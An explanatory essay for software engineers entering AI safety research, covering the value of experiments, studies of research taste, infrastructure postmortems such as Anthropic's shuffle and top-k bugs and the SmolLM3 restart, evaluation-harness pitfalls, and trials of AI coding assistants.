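Suppose a team has to choose between two training methods. Method A reliably adds 2 points of accuracy, while method B is equally likely to add 5 points or nothing. Without an experiment, the team should choose B, which adds 2.5 points on average. If an experiment showed in advance whether B works, the team would gain 5 points from B half the time and 2 points from A the other half, for an average of 3.5. The experiment is therefore worth 1 point. If A added nothing, the team would choose B whatever the experiment showed, so the experiment would be worth nothing, even though its result would be just as uncertain.

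An engineer can apply this by writing down what the team would do after each possible result. If the team would do the same thing in every case, the experiment can wait. Product engineers need this check less often, because a manager who asks for a comparison usually has a decision to make.

A failed run is also less conclusive than the calculation implies, because it usually rules out only one version of an idea. A method with three parts and ten ways to build each has 1,000 possible versions. Testing the parts separately would take 30 trials, but often nothing works until all three are right. An engineer who records only that a run failed may spend months on versions that all fail for the same reason. Finding the cause can rule out hundreds of versions at once, and it is a much better reason to stop than discouragement.

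A failed project may still help researchers choose a better next one. In *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, simulated labs that didn't explore produced substantially less work and received fewer citations.

### Predicting which idea will win

If experienced researchers can tell which ideas will work, they should be able to predict results they haven't seen. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from conference papers. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as improving a model's reasoning, and the descriptions left out the results. The winner was the idea that had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

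Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five language-model topics, to judge 45 pairs. The researchers had written 19 papers on average and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best researchers on each topic were right 60.0% of the time, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same questions. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs and 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

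The experts' result is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks. With only 45 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than average, at least for the trained model. And because every idea came from a published comparison, the experts didn't see most of the hopeless ideas that a research team rejects. Still, they showed no strong ability to predict winners, and mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled them.

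Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model with 8 billion weights scored 77.1% after training on most of them, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training. In both studies, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25%. On newer pairs from fields outside language processing, the small model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, and GPT-5 scored about the same.

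People did better when the choices were narrower. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described an artificial dataset and three ways to train a small network on it, then asked which would do best. It included only questions whose winner was clear across ten seeds. Ten machine-learning researchers averaged 51%, against 33% by chance, and the best got 66%. The leading language models got about 76%. A short decision tree, based largely on the learning rate and the choice of optimiser, got 61.8%. Much of the skill here therefore consists of rules that an engineer could write down.

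The models were less accurate when the answer depended on the data. Ren and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell to between 46% and 50% when changing only the dataset changed the winner. A newcomer who learns general rules about learning rates should expect the same difficulty.

Predicting the size of an effect is harder than predicting its direction. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to forecast how 269 changes would affect scores in eight machine-learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its forecasts explained only half the variation in the results. Every model underestimated the large effects. Half of the changes came from a request to make the score worse, which probably made the direction easier to guess than if all of them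 had been meant to help.

| Study | What they had to predict | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Better of two published ideas | 48.9% (chance 50%) | 64.4% (chance 25%) |
| Mule and colleagues | Better of two ideas on a leaderboard | not tested | 77.1% (chance 25%) |
| Ren and colleagues | Best of three training recipes | 51% (chance 33%) | about 76% (chance 33%) |
| Bansal and colleagues | Whether a change helps or harms | not tested | 82% (chance about 50%) |

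If experts can barely predict which ideas will work, a quick test is more useful than a confident opinion. Suppose exactly one of two ideas works and each takes five days to try. Someone who guesses which to try first needs 7.5 days on average to find the one that works. A forecaster who is right 64% of the time needs 6.8 days. A half-day pilot that picks the right idea 90% of the time reduces the average to 6.0 days, including the pilot. An engineer who can build such pilots quickly can therefore largely make up for being poor at predicting which ideas will work.

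### Choosing a series of experiments

Researchers usually choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one, rather than picking a winner from two descriptions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in 24 human experts and 20 AI models on eight problems, such as selecting training data. The person or model only described the experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU.

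Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing each participant needed to reach the same score, using the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The experts matched the final score of o1, an older OpenAI model, with about 7% of its computing budget. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The gap between the experts and o1 is good evidence that the choice of experiments matters, because both used the same coding agent.

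The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. They also typically changed one thing per experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a new seed, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through. An engineer can copy the experts' habits immediately, without being good at predicting results.

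Writing down when to abandon a run may also help. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and it often recorded numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

All the problems came with a clear score to improve. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested a version that hid the scoring rule. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, but with only four tasks the result wasn't statistically significant. Choosing the measure of success is a large part of real research. *TasteVal* doesn't test how well models choose the problem, which is an even larger part.

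Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave AI models more of that freedom. Six models read recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them before a separate agent ran every one. Three models, two of which were among the six, then judged the results. Of 415 experiments, they rated 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

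The proposing model's first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment it had written first worked about as well. The models also tended to prefer safe experiments. The predicted result occurred for 47% of their first choices and 29% of their last choices. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, so people may well do the same.

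### How people learn to choose

The page *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, calls taste an intuition. Researchers give three main accounts of how people acquire it: by running many quick experiments, by studying past work, and by learning from a mentor.

The case for quick experiments depends on how soon they give feedback. A guide for newcomers to interpretability sorts research skills by how long feedback takes: hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding when to change direction, and months for finding good research ideas. It advises learning the skills with the fastest feedback first. Related advice is to predict each result before seeing it.

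At the usual error rates, it takes about 194 forecasts to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. Someone who makes five forecasts a week would have enough within 10 months, but someone who judges only whole projects and finishes three a year would need 65 years. Practice doesn't guarantee improvement, though. The researchers in *ArchitectureIQ* did not improve significantly over 50 questions, although 50 may have been too few. Small experiments also give no practice in choosing large questions, and Rahtz found that eight months of reproducing a paper had barely improved his research ability.

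In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training GPT-4.1 on earlier results raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. Training it on its own explanations of those results, instead of the results alone, gave about 48%. The training used thousands of pairs with the answers attached, while people mostly read papers with the results in the abstract and seldom have to commit to a prediction. The 25 experts had read and written many papers, but this didn't help them much on the 45 pairs. An engineer could practice more like the model by reading only a paper's method, writing down a forecast and then reading the results.

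Published results also omit many failed ideas, so they are a poor guide to how often ideas fail. Written rules may still be a useful shortcut. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 collect lessons from answered questions, and a list of 20 of these lessons raised the much older GPT-4o's accuracy almost to Opus 5's.

A mentor can respond to a plan in minutes, whereas the experiment itself might take months. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS mentoring programme, participants thought their research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of 10. They reported larger gains in technical depth (1.53) and breadth of knowledge (1.93). Because participants rated their own progress and there was no comparison group, these results are weak evidence that mentoring works and don't show whether it works better than practice.

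### Whether taste is only agreement

Research taste might be little more than agreement with a community's current preferences. Mentors can teach only what they believe, and someone who learns to predict which proposals senior researchers like will get better references and more offers, even if those proposals don't lead to better research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree on which of two proposals is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in other pairs 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, it matched 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

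Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a large gap between the scores, which left 92 comparisons on which researchers agreed about 77% of the time. This suggests that researchers share some taste in clear cases, but a newcomer who asked two mentors about an ordinary pair of proposals would often get opposite answers. The experts recruited by Wen and colleagues agreed little more. Each matched the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

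Experts can also agree on a judgment that is wrong. Kanke describes earlier work in which expert reviewers rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. Tests of taste can also be misleading when applicants misuse AI. On MATS's applicant test, the 24 people flagged for misusing AI averaged 64 points, the same as applicants who received the top grade, but mentors shortlisted far fewer of them.

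The objection is weakest when researchers are choosing experiments within a given problem. *ArchitectureIQ* and *TasteVal* took their answers from training runs rather than from opinion, and researchers did clearly better than chance in the first and far better than older models in the second. The objection is much harder to dismiss when researchers are choosing which problems to work on. A training run can't show whether its question was worth asking, and the ideas that reviewers had rated more novel lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

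Even there, other people's preferences are informative. The value of a result depends on whether it would change a decision, and the people making those decisions are often in the same community. Before testing a project idea, an engineer can ask them what they would do differently if it worked, which is more useful than asking whether they like it.

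## Reports from large systems: where distributed systems, testing and tooling skills carry over

Once a team has chosen an experiment, someone has to make it run, often across many machines. Companies sometimes publish detailed accounts of this work, including what broke and how they fixed it. These accounts can show quite precisely what someone had to know to find a particular fault, but not how common such faults are, because companies choose what to publish and tend to leave out routine work.

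### Shuffling more data than a machine can hold

Interpretability researchers look for concepts inside a model by training small networks, called sparse autoencoders, on its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Activations take far more space than text. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project on an open model with 8 billion weights, each token took 2 bytes as text and 8,192 bytes as activations from a single layer.

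A program that saves activations as it reads text stores the activations for each passage's tokens side by side. If passages average 1,000 tokens, a batch of 4,096 neighbouring activations comes from about five passages, which may have little in common with the rest of the data. This problem is worst when similar passages are also stored together, for example with all the code before all the fiction.

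A one-weight model shows the effect of example order. The input is always 1, and the target is 4 for the first thousand examples and 6 for the next thousand, so the best weight is 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step moves the weight 2% of the way to the current target. After the last example, the weight is almost exactly 6, and the average loss over all the examples is 2. With the same examples in random order, the weight usually ends within 0.2 of 5, and the average loss is about 1.

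Shuffling is trivial when the data fit in memory, but Anthropic had 100 terabytes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's 2024 account, describes the team's first method, which read the whole dataset again for each chunk of shuffled output. If a chunk is 100 gigabytes, there are 1,000 chunks, and the program reads 100,000 terabytes in all. This took days, so the team replaced it with a shuffle in several passes. With the same chunk size, a two-pass version works like this:

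1. Divide the data into 1,000 files of 100 gigabytes and share them out among the machines.
2. Read each file once, assign every row at random to one of 1,000 groups, and write a separate piece of about 100 megabytes for each group.
3. For each group, collect its 1,000 pieces, load them into one machine's memory, shuffle the rows and write them out.

The machines read every row twice, for a total of 200 terabytes, 500 times less than before. They don't need to communicate during a pass, and if one fails, another can redo its file. The shuffle is still perfect, because the machines choose each row's group and its place within the group at random. Adding a pass that splits every group again before loading it would extend the method to 100 petabytes.

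An engineer who has sorted large logs across many machines could have built this in the first week. They would also know how to test it, using a row count and a checksum that ignores order to check that the output contains every row exactly once.

Deciding how thorough the shuffle has to be takes more knowledge of training. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled activations for a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders only within buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would help little but didn't check systematically. Guide Labs warns in *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises* that shuffling within separate parts of a dataset can make training erratic. Both may be right, because the effect depends on how alike neighbouring examples are. An engineer can't settle this by reading the code and would have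 to train with both kinds of shuffle, using several seeds for each.

The comparison also needs a good measure of success. Templeton and colleagues stress that the loss is only a proxy for whether people can interpret the features. In their largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. An engineer who watched only pipeline speed and the falling loss would have missed the dead features.

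Whether to save activations to disk depends on research plans. Saving them makes sense for researchers who expect to retrain many times with different settings, but a team that already knows its settings can generate them during training. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) of activations because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again. *Llama Scope* instead generated activations during training. The language model filled a buffer with them, the autoencoders used them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer whenever it was half empty.

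### Collecting activations from a trillion-weight model

Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new variety. But models have grown, so collecting their activations is now a large job in itself. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. At 100 tokens a second, this would have taken nearly a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, a fast inference engine, and reached 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could finish in six hours.

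Much of the work was ordinary systems programming. Writing to disk is slower than running the model, so the program first copies each activation to a buffer in GPU memory. One background thread moves it to main memory, and another compresses it and writes it to disk. The model waits for the disk only if the buffers fill up.

The inference engine also joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch and cuts long passages into pieces, so Goodfire had to record which passage and position every activation came from. A mistake in these labels could go unnoticed. If every label were off by one position, the autoencoder would still train normally, because the activations would be correct, but researchers would connect each feature with the wrong word.

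Each of the eight GPUs computes only part of a layer's result. Saving the numbers before the GPUs had combined their work would have given eight incomplete versions, so Goodfire saved them just afterward. A systems engineer could write the code for this, but has to know enough about the structure of a transformer to find the right place to save the numbers.

### Three faults in Anthropic's service

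In August and early September 2025, people complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic, which runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, found three faults that overlapped in time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the complaints were hard to interpret because the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware.

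One fault, in routing, sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, so once someone's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too.

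Because routing was sticky, a small group of users received poor answers repeatedly while most people noticed nothing. If the system had chosen a server independently for each request, then at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

A second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. So Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code. According to InfoQ, the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

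Anyone who has run a large web service could have helped with these two faults as soon as they joined, even if they knew almost nothing about how a language model learns. They would compare complaints by server type, look for recent configuration changes and roll back to the last version that worked.

The remaining fault was in how the TPU servers chose the next token. Claude chooses only from the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99. The servers found these tokens with approximate top-k, a fast operation that returns roughly the k largest values without sorting the whole vocabulary.

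The trouble dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token even at temperature 0, a setting at which they should always choose it. The model computed probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format with widely spaced numbers, but the compiler could run some steps in FP32 because TPUs handle that format natively.

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4000, both round to about 0.4004 in BF16. A step that uses BF16 treats them as tied and may select either, while a step that uses FP32 selects the first. When two steps rank different tokens highest, the most probable token can be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround, and on 26 August 2025 it released a rewrite meant to remove the cause.

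The rewrite exposed a different error, which the workaround had presumably been hiding. For some inputs, the compiled version of approximate top-k returned completely wrong tokens. The error was intermittent, and Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic restored the earlier code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k with higher precision and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

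An experienced engineer would know how to search recent releases for the one that caused the fault and roll it back. To explain the fault, they would also have to know how a model picks its next token, why the highest-scoring token can differ between two number formats, and that a compiler may change the format automatically.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic's evaluations of its models didn't show the decline that users reported. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations in which something had gone wrong.

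Sampling error may be another reason the problem was hard to detect. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would fall by less than a point. If 16% went to the wrong server and that server made the model 10 points less accurate, the score would fall by only 1.6 points. Evaluating each type of server separately would have been far more likely to reveal the problem, because the full 10-point drop would have appeared in the score for one type.

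Testing for the top-k error doesn't require statistics. A test can pass the same probabilities to the approximate operation and to a full sort, then check that both results include the most likely token. An approximate operation may miss a few tokens near the bottom of its list, but missing the most likely one is a bug. InfoQ reports a similar criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests and by a plan that relied mainly on more evaluations.

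The criticism is fair, although one ordinary unit test might well have passed, since the error appeared only under some conditions. To catch it, a test would have had to run many different inputs on real TPUs with the same compiler settings as the live service. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints.

More faults reached users the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in its coding product and related tools, and reports that the API was not affected. One change was a caching bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and another was an instruction to keep answers short. According to InfoQ (2026), neither internal evaluations nor employees' own use of the product revealed any of the three, partly because staff weren't using the same setup as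 customers. The long-standing software practice of testing the version customers use applies here unchanged.

### Why Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3

Hugging Face planned to train SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens, but restarted training after the first trillion. The company's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains why.

The fault was in how the system divided the model among GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different examples, while tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices between GPUs (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026). SmolLM3 used both. Each GPU filled its slice of a matrix with random starting weights, but all of them used the same seed, so the slices started out identical. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) records that the fix was to add each GPU's number to the seed.

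Copies are harmful because training may never make them differ. Suppose two GPUs hold two weights each, and for an input of 1, the model multiplies each GPU's weights together and adds the two products. If both GPUs start with weights of 1 and 2, the prediction is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. With a target of 6, the gradients are −8 and −4 on each GPU, so both make the same change at this step and every later one. The model still learns, but the second pair of weights only duplicates the first.

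The loss curve looked fine, but Hugging Face noticed the problem because the model did worse than expected on capability evaluations. The team had kept checkpoints from training SmolLM2, its earlier model with 1.7 billion weights, so it could compare the two models at the same stage. The new model, with 3 billion weights, should have been ahead, but its scores were similar and levelled off at about the same points, as might be expected of a model that size with half its weights copied. Without the old checkpoints, the team could have compared its unfinished model only with finished ones, and would have learned much less.

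This comparison showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause, because the two projects differed in data, design and software. Tensor parallelism was a possible cause, since SmolLM2 had been small enough to train without it. Hugging Face therefore trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with SmolLM3's settings twice, once with tensor parallelism and once without, and the model trained with it did worse. Software engineers isolate bugs in the same way, and TTrace automates a related comparison between split and unsplit versions of a model.

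Once the team knew the cause, it had to decide whether to repair the run or start again. Many faults can be corrected midway, but half of SmolLM3's weights had started out wrong, and continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. The team restarted, losing a trillion tokens of training, about 9% of the planned total.

Other faults in the same project took much less knowledge of machine learning to fix. Hugging Face expected a steady 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second and treated any lasting drop as a warning. When the speed fell, part of the cause was the data loader, which built an index that grew with the number of training steps. The team replaced it with an older loader it already trusted. A back-end engineer could have used a memory graph to find and fix this problem.

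The seed fault is harder for such an engineer because the good habit of fixing one seed everywhere can cause it. Avoiding it requires knowing which parts of a model should match and which should differ. SmolLM3's slices were identical when they should have been different, while in the BLOOM project, small layers that should have stayed identical on every GPU diverged.

### What evaluation software does to a score

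Evaluation software sends thousands of requests to a model and records the answers. Each part of it can change the result, even though it looks like plain engineering.

Retries repeat a request that failed for technical reasons. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a test's 800 easy questions and 30% of its 200 hard ones. Its true score is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Hard questions lead to longer answers, so suppose half of the hard questions time out. If the program drops those questions, the score rises to 670 out of 900, or 74.4%. If it counts them as wrong, the score falls to 67%. Retrying them with a longer time limit gives 70% again, as long as the program doesn't also retry wrong answers.

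Companies that sell access to models limit the number of requests a customer may send per minute. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks with 20 requests each needs at least 40 minutes at 500 requests a minute. If a hundred parallel processes each retry immediately after a refusal, most of the new requests will fail too. A shared queue, with longer waits after each refusal, avoids this. It also makes comparisons between models fairer, because otherwise the model with the tighter rate limit may fail more often for reasons unrelated to its ability.

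Caching stores each answer so that a researcher doesn't pay for the same request twice and can rescore everything for free after correcting a grading mistake. But if the researcher asks each question five times to measure randomness, a simple cache returns the first answer every time, and the model looks perfectly consistent. The program has to store each answer under the model's exact version, its settings, the full prompt and the attempt number. A web engineer would probably think of the first three but might miss the attempt number, because web engineers usually have no reason to want different answers to an identical request.

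Sample-level logs record every prompt, answer, grade and error. Paired comparisons need these records, and a researcher can read a few dozen failures in them to see whether the model or the grader was wrong. Reproducible environments, such as containers with fixed package versions, prevent tasks from changing after release, as some tasks in Terminal-Bench did.

### How far BlueDot's argument holds

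BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, argues that software engineers can already contribute to the field without deep machine-learning expertise. Its examples include diagnosing why evaluations partly fail overnight, handling timeouts, managing rate limits for a whole team and raising GPU utilisation from 30% to 90%. Engineers can also build tools for researchers, treating them as customers, or repeat a published experiment on another model. BlueDot thinks engineers can usually get the context they lack by asking researchers good questions, and that they need far more expertise only for tasks like inventing training methods or leading a research programme.

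Much of this fits the reports from Anthropic, Goodfire and Hugging Face. An experienced engineer could have started work immediately on the distributed shuffle, the background threads, the routing fault and the slow data loader. These problems were also important, since researchers could not have trained the largest autoencoders without a practical way to shuffle the data. Employers' complaints to MATS about applicants who struggle in large codebases also suggest that engineering experience is valuable.

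Asking researchers for context works less well when nobody knows that a requirement exists. An engineer can deliver shuffled rows if a researcher asks for them. But probably nobody at Hugging Face had written down that the slices of a matrix must start out different, and an engineer who didn't know this would have had no reason to ask. The same is true of the compiler that changed number formats.

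Still, neither fault took deep expertise to understand. A four-weight example is enough to show why identical weights stay identical, and rounding takes an afternoon to learn. BlueDot wrote its post for graduates of its technical course, who already have some of these basics. Its argument is convincing for them and for engineers who work closely with a researcher. An engineer without that background could do the same tasks but would be more likely to introduce a silent bug.

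### Exact tests, tolerances and thresholds

Engineers who bring their testing habits into this work have to decide how exact each test can be.

| What the test covers | When it passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling and masks | The result matches exactly | Every activation appears once after the shuffle |
| Arithmetic | The difference is within normal rounding | Two programs compute nearly the same probabilities |
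| Training results | The average of several runs stays above a threshold | A new data loader doesn't lower accuracy |

Exact tests are the quickest to run and suit more of the code than newcomers may expect. While training SmolLM3 to hold conversations, Hugging Face's team chatted with unfinished versions of the model and discovered that the team's data-processing code had deleted every system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A test that counted these messages before and after processing would have caught the bug in seconds.

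When a test compares numbers, its tolerance has to suit their size. A test that allows any difference below 0.001 will accept a probability of 0.0002 when the right answer is 0.0004, an error of 50%. A limit of 1% of the expected value would catch that error, but it would also reject a correct result when the expected value is zero and rounding leaves a tiny remainder. Testing libraries therefore usually combine a relative limit with a small absolute one.

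Tests of training results need a threshold based on how much those results normally vary. Suppose accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A nightly test that trains once and raises an alarm below 67% will give a false alarm about eight times a year and catch a real 3-point drop only half the time. A test that averages four runs and raises an alarm below 68.5% has the same false alarm rate and catches that drop 98% of the time. It takes four times as much computing, so a team might run it weekly.

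Researchers set such thresholds for improvements too. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), its interpretability team generally welcomed a change to its autoencoder training if the change consistently lowered the loss by at least 1% across models and settings, or if it left the loss about the same and simplified the setup.

An engineer can often replace a slow statistical test with a fast exact one. Hugging Face needed a trillion tokens and a set of evaluations to notice the seed fault, but a program could have checked that no two slices were equal before the first training step. Writing that test requires knowing that the slices should differ, but making sure it runs on every change is ordinary software engineering.

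### When production standards slow research down

Good production code handles unusual inputs, has thorough tests and is easy for others to extend. Code for an experiment that will run once needs little of this. In a summary of a discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers, Strad reports that much of their work is deciding whether to write something quickly or carefully. They kept a simple method of shuffling their data while it was fast enough, and redesigned it when growing datasets made it a bottleneck for later experiments.

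If a better version takes 40 hours to write and saves nine hours of waiting per run, the engineer recovers that time on the fifth run, or later if they have other work to do while waiting. Many ideas fail on the first or second run, before the engineer has recovered the 40 hours.

Limiting what code has to do can save as much time as writing it roughly. Goodfire needed activations only from existing text, so it did not support an optimisation that mainly speeds up generating new text. A general-purpose product might have needed to process existing text and generate new text efficiently.

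Even in a script that will be used for only an afternoon, the engineer should save the exact code and settings, keep the individual results, and check that the data are complete, because a mistake in any of these steps can make the experiment's answer wrong. Flexible interfaces, full test coverage and support for other people's machines can wait until a second person wants to use the code.

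## Trials of AI coding tools: which skills they replace and which they leave

Many engineers no longer write such a script themselves, because a coding agent can produce it in minutes. If agents write nearly all the code, a software engineer might reasonably ask whether tensors, rounding and experimental design are still worth learning. Company figures show how much work agents now do, and trials give a rough idea of what people still need to know.

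### How much of the work agents do

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a company securities filing summarised in a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who used to check 200 new lines a day would now have 9,000 to check, too many to read carefully.

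Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports an estimate of Claude's share of the work, which is more relevant than its share of the code. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic did about 90% of the work in "collaboration" with Claude, which means that the model did large chunks under close human direction. If the 90% includes the 26%, people were still directing Claude closely in almost two-thirds of the work. Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings for the 26%, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

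Google's figures show a similar difference between writing code and running a project. AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Yet Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an October 2026 report in which Google DeepMind said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the October report unless AI's contribution grew very quickly or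 the company was measuring different things.

### Agents against human experts

In an early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a small web server. Those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The researchers thought such tools might help people move into software careers.

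METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) tested work closer to a research engineer's job. It gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems, such as making a GPU program faster or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of extra time, scoring slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and about twice as high with 32 hours in total.

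That advantage hasn't lasted on problems with a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget more efficiently than the human experts. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

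Tests like *RE-Bench* cover a large part of the job: understanding unfamiliar training code, making it faster, choosing settings and deciding what to try within a budget. But the test designers have already chosen the problem, written a working starting point and defined success. The tests also don't include the large shared codebases that employers mentioned to MATS, or colleagues who need to know whether they can rely on the result. *ARE-bench* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work by testing agents on researchers' real sessions and workspaces.

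Agents can also draw on written expertise that a newcomer lacks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes condensing 908 documents from open-source projects into short notes on subjects such as data formats, known pitfalls and silent failures in reinforcement learning. An agent training a model to solve competition mathematics problems consulted the notes about 60 times per run, but only about twice when a person had guided its first decision. The agent also had instructions for writing new notes but never wrote any. An engineer who kept no notes would repeat old mistakes, as the MATS participant did without a log.

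### Learning with an assistant

A tool that helps someone finish a task may also reduce what they learn from it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial for Anthropic. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python every week for over a year but had never used Trio, a library for programs that keep several tasks going at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group could ask an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request. The other group had only web search and documentation, according to AI Productivity, a technology website. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

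The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The published effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 30 percentage points for the score gap, so we can be fairly confident that the assistant reduced learning, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

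The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the participants into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
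| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

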